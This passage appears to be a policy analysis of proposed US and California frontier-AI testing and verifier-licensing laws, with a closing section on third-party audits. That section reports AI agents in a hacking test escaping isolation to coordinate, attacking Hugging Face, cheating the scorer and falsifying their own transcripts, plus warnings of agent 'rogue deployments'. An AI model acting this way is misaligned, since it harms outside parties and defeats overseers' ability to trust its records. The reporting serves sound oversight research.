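The bill would let a developer release a covered model without facing daily fines as long as it took part in the programme and supplied the information requested. A developer whose model did very badly in the tests could lawfully release it the next day. The programme's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later laws. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

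Some of the bill's definitions would make testing difficult. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which could cover an ordinary programming error. The department would also have to estimate the likelihood of "significant erosion" of healthy labour markets, which no laboratory can observe by testing one model. The department could change its tests at any time, but changing the definition of which systems the law covers would require a joint resolution of Congress. Biometric Update points out that better algorithms can make models more capable without extra computing power, so a dangerous system could fall below the bill's fixed computing threshold. The bill also authorises no money.

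Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would leave more of these details to officials. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, and the NSA would review a model before its first release and again after any substantial change. MeriTalk reports that reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. That list is more manageable than the one in the U.S. Senate bill. The NSA would have 30 days to complete its review and could extend it only once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

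Third Way's plan is the strictest. Sexton compares AI models with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which the government vets before they reach the public, and argues that models that fail review should stay off the market. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first. Decisions to block or release a model would be temporary and reversible where possible, and testing would continue after release.

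Reviewers would have to decide whether a model is safe to release, but no existing test can show that a highly capable model lacks a dangerous ability. Sexton acknowledges that a finding of safety is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". A government could more easily defend a narrower rule that blocked a model only when testers had evidence of danger, such as repeatedly getting usable weapons instructions from it despite its safeguards. That rule would still let through models whose dangers the testers missed.

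The developers disagree about how much power the tester should have. According to Khan, OpenAI proposes a compulsory CAISI evaluation whose results the developer would have to publish but could otherwise ignore. Anthropic proposes a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

None of these plans is law. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in those elections. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think it is unclear what the new Congress will do about AI.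 Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and Trump could veto them.

### Staff, speed and missed deadlines

Critics of government testing worry that it would be too slow. Sexton notes that developers release frontier models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to reach a decision.

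However, the Food and Drug Administration oversees a huge number of products, while Khan puts the number of frontier AI developers at roughly five. She points out that governments usually turn to private assessors when they have too much work to do themselves, as in FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services. She argues that with so few developers, government testing could be quicker to set up than a new private industry.

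Some simple arithmetic supports her. Suppose each of five developers submits a model every two months, which makes 30 reviews a year. The average number under way at once is the number of reviews per year multiplied by the length of each one in years:

30 × 30/365 ≈ 2.5

If every review took the full 60 days that Gottheimer's bill allows, an average of about 5 reviews would be under way at once. If each specialist costs $500,000 a year, including equipment and computing, CAISI's present budget would pay for at most 30 people. That would provide 12 people for each 30-day review and leave nobody to build new tests. With $100 million, CAISI could employ 200 people, putting 40 on each review and leaving 100 to build new tests. The task looks manageable with the larger budget, but competing developers often release models at about the same time, so the laboratory would need enough staff for the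 busiest weeks.

It may not be able to hire those people, however. Khan says that special hiring powers, like those Congress gave the government for its semiconductor programme, would speed up recruitment but would not close the pay gap with AI companies. The experts would also have to come largely from the developers they would test, and many might later return. She recommends rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before people move between government and the developers. Private verifiers would recruit from the same small group, so they would face much the same conflict, though they could offer higher salaries.

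How quickly a laboratory can change a test also depends on the test's legal force. It can change an advisory test as soon as its staff find a better one. If failing the test would stop a developer from selling its model, American administrative law generally requires the agency to consult the public and justify a change to the binding rules. Khan thinks this process would protect the agency from pressure by developers and give companies some certainty. But it takes months, so a good law would set the level of acceptable risk through public consultation and leave the laboratory free to change the questions, tools and simulations.

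Even a fast laboratory would sometimes miss a deadline, and OpenAI's plan, like Gottheimer's, would then let the developer release its model. Khan criticises this rule in OpenAI's plan because the law would be weakest when the laboratory was busiest. The rule would also give developers a reason to submit models at the same time or to answer questions slowly, unless the time limit began only when the laboratory had everything it needed.

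If a model must instead wait until the review is finished, officials could block its release indefinitely by doing nothing, and a hostile president could leave the laboratory short of staff to hold back a particular company. Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic release. Gottheimer's bill includes one, but release is still automatic if the government misses the second deadline. For a model that has already shown a dangerous ability in testing, it would be safer to keep the restrictions until a named official decides the case, and to let the developer ask a court to intervene if the official delays.

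Reviews before release would also miss some important risks. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a developer's own testing. According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford University has cautioned that testing before release is "not enough" and urged lawmakers to add a system for reporting harmful incidents. A government laboratory could use these reports to decide what to test next.

### Political control

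A government with the power to block dangerous models can also use it to block harmless ones for political reasons. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that effectively cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton says the directive did not follow from a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety testing. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why, or what Anthropic had changed to make the model safe.

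Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but got very different treatment. He asks whether the administration was punishing Anthropic after a dispute with the Department of War, but offers no proof. The episode supports both sides of the argument about government testing. It shows why companies might fear giving the executive branch more power over releases, but also that the executive branch already has such power and can use it without any test.

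A statute could make political abuse harder by separating the testing of models from decisions about them. The laboratory would publish its method and findings, and a minister or agency head would have to explain any order that departed from them. Using licensed private verifiers instead would not remove the risk of abuse, because under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary would still decide whether to suspend a model.

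Secrecy makes this protection harder to provide. The U.S. Senate bill calls for classified testing, and for independent assessments and blind evaluations only where feasible. The public could not check most of this work, and a company might not learn exactly why its model did badly. An independent panel with security clearances could review the secret tests, and the laboratory could publish any tests that don't reveal anything dangerous.

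### Secret knowledge and independence

Some tests require secrecy. To find out whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which details are correct, and governments keep many of those details secret. The ATOMIC Act would give this job to the Energy Department's national laboratories, which already employ nuclear weapons experts. Gottheimer similarly argues that private testers in general lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

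Government laboratories' advantage in access to secret intelligence is still partly theoretical. Khan says the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use it in model testing do not yet exist in usable form. Private firms can also get clearances, as defence contractors do, but the government would still decide what they could see and would have to share dangerous knowledge with more people.

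A government laboratory also doesn't need to win business from the companies it tests. CAISI is only partly independent of them, because a developer that dislikes its findings can withdraw from voluntary testing, much as a client can leave a private verifier. The European Commission would be in a stronger position, as would the Department of Energy under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because developers could not lawfully refuse their tests.

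Developers would still influence the tests even if access were compulsory. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development, using data the developers supply. Khan warns that whoever defines such a measure also defines what counts as dangerous. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders check them.

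## How licensing private verifiers works in law

A government that doesn't want to build its own tests can license private organisations to do it. California adopted a voluntary scheme of this kind in September 2026, and the federal FRONTIER Act would make a licensed verifier compulsory for the largest developers. Neither text contains a test or a pass mark. The federal bill's clearest penalties are for developers that break their own promises, so a developer could be fined for missing a strict safety target it had set itself, but not for setting a lax target that met the federal minimum.

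### California's voluntary scheme

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in 2025 as a much stronger bill. The state attorney general would have approved private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. If one of them certified a developer's model, the developer would have had a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. That would have given developers a good reason to buy a certificate, but a lenient certifier could have left injured people without compensation.

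The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no such defence. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, along with a summary of an earlier draft in which a new state commission would have chosen the verifiers. The final law gives that job to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency.

By 1 January 2028, the agency must write the application requirements for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the criteria for designating them, and the procedures for suspending or removing them. The removal procedures must cover failures such as conflicts of interest, false statements in an application and cybersecurity lapses. The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law sets no date for the first designation and appropriates no money. Newsom issued an executive order on 18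 September that moved deadlines forward.

An applicant must show that it is competent, employs people with enough technical expertise, and can manage conflicts of interest. It must also list the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, so the applicant chooses the test. The agency can reject the application, but the law does not require officials to try the proposed methods on a real model or to find out how often those methods miss a danger.

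SB 813 also leaves "acceptable" risk undefined. Suppose one IVO approves a model if fewer than 1 in 100 attacks succeed, and another insists on fewer than 1 in 10,000. The agency could designate both, and a developer could hire the first. The agency's criteria might rule this out, but SB 813 doesn't require them to.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury could therefore treat the audit as a sign of care and still find the developer liable. This protects injured people better than the bill's 2025 version did, but it makes an audit less valuable to the developer. Unlike Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, SB 813 neither sets a required outcome nor makes developers buy oversight, so demand for IVOs will depend mostly on insurers,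 customers and developers' own caution.

A related California measure, AB 1405, provides for a public register of AI auditors and rules on their independence. The 2025 version would have required auditors to enrol with the Government Operations Agency before carrying out any AI audit that state law requires, and would have let the public report auditors' misconduct. A register helps customers identify auditors, but it doesn't show whether the auditors' tests work.

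### Three tiers of developer in the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft was 269 pages long and also covered workers, cybersecurity and research (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). It already defined IVOs (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*). The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and reworking the draft's Commerce Department provisions, according to Trahan's announcement on Capitol Releases, and introduced the revised bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026.

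The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Each tier has its own duties and all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
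| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed IVO for continuous assessment |

A developer must pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to enter a higher tier. A company that spent $20 billion developing a powerful model but used it only internally might have almost no revenue. It would then stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor, even though the bill treats internal use as a source of catastrophic risk.

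A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the system and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms made it possible to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Congress would therefore have to change the law to cover it.

### Keeping a promise and making a good one

In the annual audit, an outsider checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, whereas in the IVO's assessment, a licensed IVO judges whether the framework and the way the company runs it are good enough.

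Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that solves more than 80 per cent of a set of problems about making dangerous viruses, then releases one that solves 78 per cent. The annual auditor would check that the company tested the right version, recorded the score honestly and gave somebody the authority to stop the release. If it did all three, the company kept its promise. The independent verification organisation would have to ask whether 80 per cent was a sensible limit, whether the problems resemble the work of making a virus, and whether a better-equipped tester could have got the model to score 90.

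The two reviews can also disagree when a model is harmless. If a developer promised that 20 outside experts would test each model but used only 12, it would have broken its framework, even if the 12 did excellent work.

An annual audit is feasible now because it relies mainly on records, interviews and access to the company. The auditor would need relevant technical experience but not a federal licence, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The second review is much harder because present tests are limited.

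If a law required auditors to check only whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, developers would have a reason to promise less. The FRONTIER Act would limit this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them every year. Above that minimum, a large developer could still weaken its framework, as long as it published a justification within 30 days. The following year's auditor would check the developer against the weaker version.

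Several states already have laws on frontier AI safety. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office groups it with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as closely related laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft followed the passage of the Illinois bill, and lawyers at DLA Piper thought the draft drew on all three states' laws.

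### What counts as acceptable risk

Unlike SB 813, the federal bill defines acceptable risk. A developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also have one of several causes, such as the model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack or escaping its developer's control.

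In its simplest form, the test is:

B > p<sub>1</sub>L<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>L<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>L<sub>n</sub>

Here B is the expected benefit of the model, p is the probability of each type of disaster and L is the loss it would cause.

This definition would allow very large risks. Suppose a model brings society $20 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. If several developers each ran a model like this, a disaster within a few decades would be more likely than not.

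The definition also compares total benefits with total risk, so it doesn't account for whether another precaution would be worthwhile. In the same example, a safeguard that cost $10 million a year and halved the risk would save an expected $5 billion. American courts often treat failure to take such a cheap precaution as negligence. But the bill's definition would not require the safeguard, because the model's benefits already outweigh its risk.

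The result would also depend on numbers that nobody can measure. If the IVO put the yearly chance of disaster at 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the expected loss would rise to $30 billion and the model would fail, but no current test can distinguish between those two probabilities. The IVO would also have to make political choices about whose benefits to count and what dollar value to assign to a death.

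The Under Secretary could fix much of this, because the bill lets that official set minimum requirements for assessments. For example, a regulation could set a maximum probability for each type of disaster, or require any safeguard that costs much less than the harm it is likely to prevent. But Congress would be leaving the bill's most important political choice to an appointed official or, if the official did nothing, to private verifiers.

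### Getting and losing a federal licence

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. An applicant would then submit a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it proposes, how it would get a developer to correct problems, and how it would keep up with new technology. It would also have to list its subcontractors and show that its staff were qualified. As in California, the applicant proposes the test and the government decides whether to accept it.

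The federal standard is far more demanding. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable risk. No honest applicant could meet that standard today if it were read literally, so the Under Secretary would have to interpret it loosely or refuse every application.

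Developers' duty to hire an IVO starts up to a year after the first IVO with room for a client receives its licence, so it would never start if no IVO got one. If writing the rules took the full 180 days and the first licence took another six months, the duty could start as late as about two years after the bill became law. An administration hostile to regulation could postpone the duty indefinitely by finding every application inadequate.

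The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence for the reasons Hadfield and Freedman suggest, such as a misleading plan or outdated methods. The bill adds two more: that the IVO failed to follow its plan in an important way, or that models it had verified did not achieve acceptable risk. However, an IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This exception is sensible because verifiers would otherwise have a reason to avoid the developers that most need checking.

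An IVO that did careless work would face almost no sanction except losing its licence. The bill would make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have assessed, unless someone can prove that wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of such misconduct, and one that negligently missed an obvious danger would owe the victims nothing. Without this immunity, a single lawsuit could bankrupt a small verifier, and few might enter the market.

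### What happens after a bad finding

An IVO would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it had responded or planned to respond to each recommendation. The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether those responses were enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted version of the report.

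A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a report or lying in one. But the bill sets no direct penalty for running an unacceptable risk, or for rejecting the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Those rules might fill this gap, but the bill has little detail on what they should contain.

By contrast, the bill explicitly requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, and breaking one could also cost up to $1 million a day. A company that set itself a strict limit and narrowly failed to meet it would therefore face more legal risk than one with a loose limit that its IVO had condemned.

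The government could stop a model only in an emergency. If an IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then issue a 90-day order, renewable with a new written finding each time. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

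The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, but generally could not go to court until the Secretary issued the longer order. The bill also forbids every other federal official, including the president, to use any other means to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026, the government could not have relied on that ground for the export control directive that cut off Anthropic's Fable 5, though it could have tried to justify the directive on a different one.

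Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. This is the most important change the bill needs. It would give officials an option between a report and a suspension, such as ordering a developer to add a safeguard within 60 days. Without such a power, even a very good verifier might find a serious problem and be unable to get it fixed.

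Arranged by the five decisions that make up a test, the schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | Acceptable risk | Measurable property | Test procedure | Who runs the test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Undefined | IVO proposes it | IVO proposes it, and the agency may reject the application | IVO, if a developer hires one | A court may consider the audit |
| FRONTIER Act: annual audit | Developer, above a federal minimum | Developer | Developer | Developer or its contractors; an outside auditor checks compliance | Fines for breaking the framework |
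| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | Congress, as a balance of benefit and risk that the IVO must estimate | IVO | IVO, in a plan the Under Secretary approves | Licensed IVO | Recommendations; suspension only for imminent catastrophic risk |

Illinois' SB 315 is closest in purpose to the annual audit's framework rules, because Trahan's office groups it with laws on developers' safety practices rather than with schemes for licensing verifiers.

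### Federal law against state law

The sponsors have twice changed how far the federal law would override state laws. The June draft would have put a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI development. The block in the July bill is narrower but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

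Rep. Trahan's office says the July clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. SB 813 would probably survive, because it puts duties on a state agency and on verifiers but not on developers. However, the clause would prevent California from later requiring frontier developers to hire those verifiers to check for catastrophic risk.

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the new version would set a federal floor, so more protective state laws would stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. For example, a court might struggle to decide whether a state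 law requiring developers to publish one annual audit in full protects people more than two partly redacted federal assessments.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) gives the main positions in the dispute over federal preemption. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one set of rules because conflicting state laws are expensive, especially for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines but objects to a three-year block on state laws, since "three years is a lifetime in AI." Schruers' point about small businesses barely applies to this bill, because its audit duties cover only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. But those companies would still benefit from one national audit instead of several similar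 ones.

The July bill also leaves out the June draft's whistleblower protections. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticises this omission. Employees could report a dangerous incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but nothing in the bill would stop their employer from firing them if it found out. This could also weaken audits, because an auditor may not know which records to request unless an employee tells them.

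In early December 2026, the bill is still far from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and Trahan's full revised text had not appeared by 29 November. Like other pending bills, it will lapse in January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will have a 56 to 44 majority in the new Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, but ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 votes, so a new version would need some Republican support.

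### Licensing methods that nobody has validated

Critics can reasonably object that a licence may make an untested method look reliable. Neither text requires a verifier to show how often its methods miss a danger or raise a false alarm. SB 813 requires the agency to publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but many customers will never read it and may see only that a state-approved verifier has passed the product.

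Fathom replies that the FRONTIER Act does not fix one testing method in law. Competing verifiers can improve their tests, and the government can revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field." This is a good answer for frequent harms but not for rare catastrophes, because going without one is little evidence that a verifier's tests work.

The bill offers a better reply. The Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, although using this power requires a capable government. Even with the best tool in the AuditBench exercise, the investigator missed the planted habit in 42 per cent of runs. If two verifiers each independently missed a real danger that often, both would miss it about 18 per cent of the time. If they used the same tool, the second assessment might add almost nothing, so the Under Secretary should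 choose a second verifier with different methods.

Officials could also require applicants to search for planted flaws before getting a licence, and publish the error rates. They could limit what a licence allows a verifier to claim, for example by letting an IVO certify only that a company had followed its procedures, or that a particular attack worked. Such claims would be less useful for a developer's marketing, but they would be honest. Both texts would let officials write these rules but don't require them to.

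### Limits on giving public power to private bodies

American courts may also object if a licensed verifier gets too much power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a public commission set them. A private body can therefore help the government regulate as long as a public official stays in charge.

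In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington applied this principle to FINRA, the private regulator of brokerage firms that Hadfield and Freedman use as a precedent for IVOs. FINRA was trying to expel a firm called Alpine Securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission could review the decision, but Alpine might go out of business before it did. The court held that Alpine was likely to win its argument that this gave a private body too much unsupervised power. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the commission had reviewed the decision or the time to request a review had passed. The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA's other work in place.

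The Supreme Court was more permissive in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). It allowed a private company to calculate how much money a federal fund for telephone and internet services needed, because the company advised a federal agency that made the final decisions.

The FRONTIER Act would probably survive this kind of challenge. An IVO could demand records and recommend changes, but only the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model, and only federal or state attorneys general could sue for a fine. The Under Secretary would approve the IVO's methods and could order a new assessment. Developers would choose their own IVO, which would have to be independent of the AI industry, so the bill would not let companies regulate their competitors as the coal law did.

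Hadfield and Clark's original model is more vulnerable, because their private regulators could impose requirements on developers and collect fines. A law that let an IVO's bad finding automatically block a release would have the same weakness. The FINRA ruling suggests that a public official could fix this by reviewing the decision before it seriously damages the company. The official would need enough technical staff to review it quickly.

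SB 813 carries less legal risk because nobody has to use a verifier and verifiers cannot punish anyone. Federal limits on delegation also mainly concern the powers of Congress and federal agencies, so a challenge to a state scheme would have to rest largely on other constitutional rules.

Losing a case could be especially damaging if the federal law had already displaced state laws. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post about the bill, calls it risky to override named state laws with a federal scheme that might not survive review. The July text has no clause for what happens if a court strikes down only part of it. A court could block the IVO system but leave the limits on state laws in force, and then neither the federal government nor the states could require an outside judgement of whether a developer's safety framework was good enough. Trahan's federal floor would reduce this danger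 because stricter state laws would still apply.

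## What third-party audits have done so far

Private organisations already examine frontier developers, although they hold no licence and no law requires the work. They have established important facts about what AI models do inside the companies that build them. But non-profits did most of this work, developers decided how much the auditors could see, and commercial firms have mostly sold checks against existing standards. One contractor's faulty tests also let models break into real companies.

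### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, models that work on a task by themselves for long periods, through a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Hundreds of them ended up attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

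OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July, for which it supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. It had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so agents that took no part were probably missing. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August. On the last visit, it gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts from agents that had come across a shared message board, whether or not they joined the attack.

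The team obtained about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. It could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had restricted access to after the incident.

Nobody could have read all this material in six days. If an average transcript contained two million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the set would total about two billion words, which would take one person more than 60 years to read at 250 words a minute, 40 hours a week. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own model. OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold and turned off the safety filters that had obstructed the analysis.

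This investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that Sol, the model doing the analysis, came from the same family as the attackers. Sol itself accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. CAISI's whole annual budget would cover the computing for about 37 such investigations, leaving nothing for staff.

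### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started with an impossible task. ExploitGym's designers estimate that nobody could break into 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs in the way the test requires. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they joined the attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

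Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so an agent could have submitted an answer obtained this way and received full marks. OpenAI would then have counted cheating as hacking skill.

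The agents also learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they admit that they might have missed more skilful falsification. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the work, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Falsification is still a serious problem for auditors, because they rely heavily on transcripts.

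To check how complete their data was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board. That is ample for estimating how many agents took part, but the transcripts could still have missed rare events, such as an agent successfully deleting the record of what it had done.

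Sol was an unreliable assistant. One of its agents left a lot of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When one agent tried to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand but could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them.

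### The terms OpenAI set

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, including one OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, how training had produced the behaviour and the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

These are large omissions by METR's own standards. In July it had proposed that investigators try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. It thought a full investigation might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

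OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version contained more than 100. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

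METR worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. It acknowledges that this affected its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her the same thing: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

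OpenAI used some of the investigation's findings in its own report on the incident. The investigation reconstructed what happened impressively well, and the public would know much less without it. But its terms excluded OpenAI's remedies, so it could not show whether the company had fixed the problem.

### Reviews of developers' risk reports

Outside tests before a model's release are usually small. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, which was one reason it drew no firm conclusions. METR (2025) began to supplement such tests with assessments of whole companies, which also draw on information the companies provide.

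Some audits review what a developer writes about its own risks. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the evidence METR received, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

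METR's review affected what Anthropic tells the public. METR (2026) published the original review alongside an updated one that reflected changes METR expected Anthropic to make to its report. A clearer account of a risk helps regulators, though it does not make the model safer.

METR says one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This kind of exercise tests a company's safety practices better than reading its policies does, because a monitoring system can seem sound in a written description and still miss an attack.

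METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest thing to a pilot audit of the whole industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also supplied private information, such as how they used the models internally.

The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026), published in May, is that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's agents were organising themselves on their message board. The warning was good, but it did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

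METR's next large study of a developer examined how fast Anthropic was developing its AI. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded in November that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. That figure is uncertain, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. It also says METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

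Anthropic redacted much of this report, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement on one of the most important questions in the report.

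McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would analyze where it stands against its own safety framework and introduce new safety measures. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report, thought Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in that framework for "dramatic acceleration".

### Tests that broke into real companies

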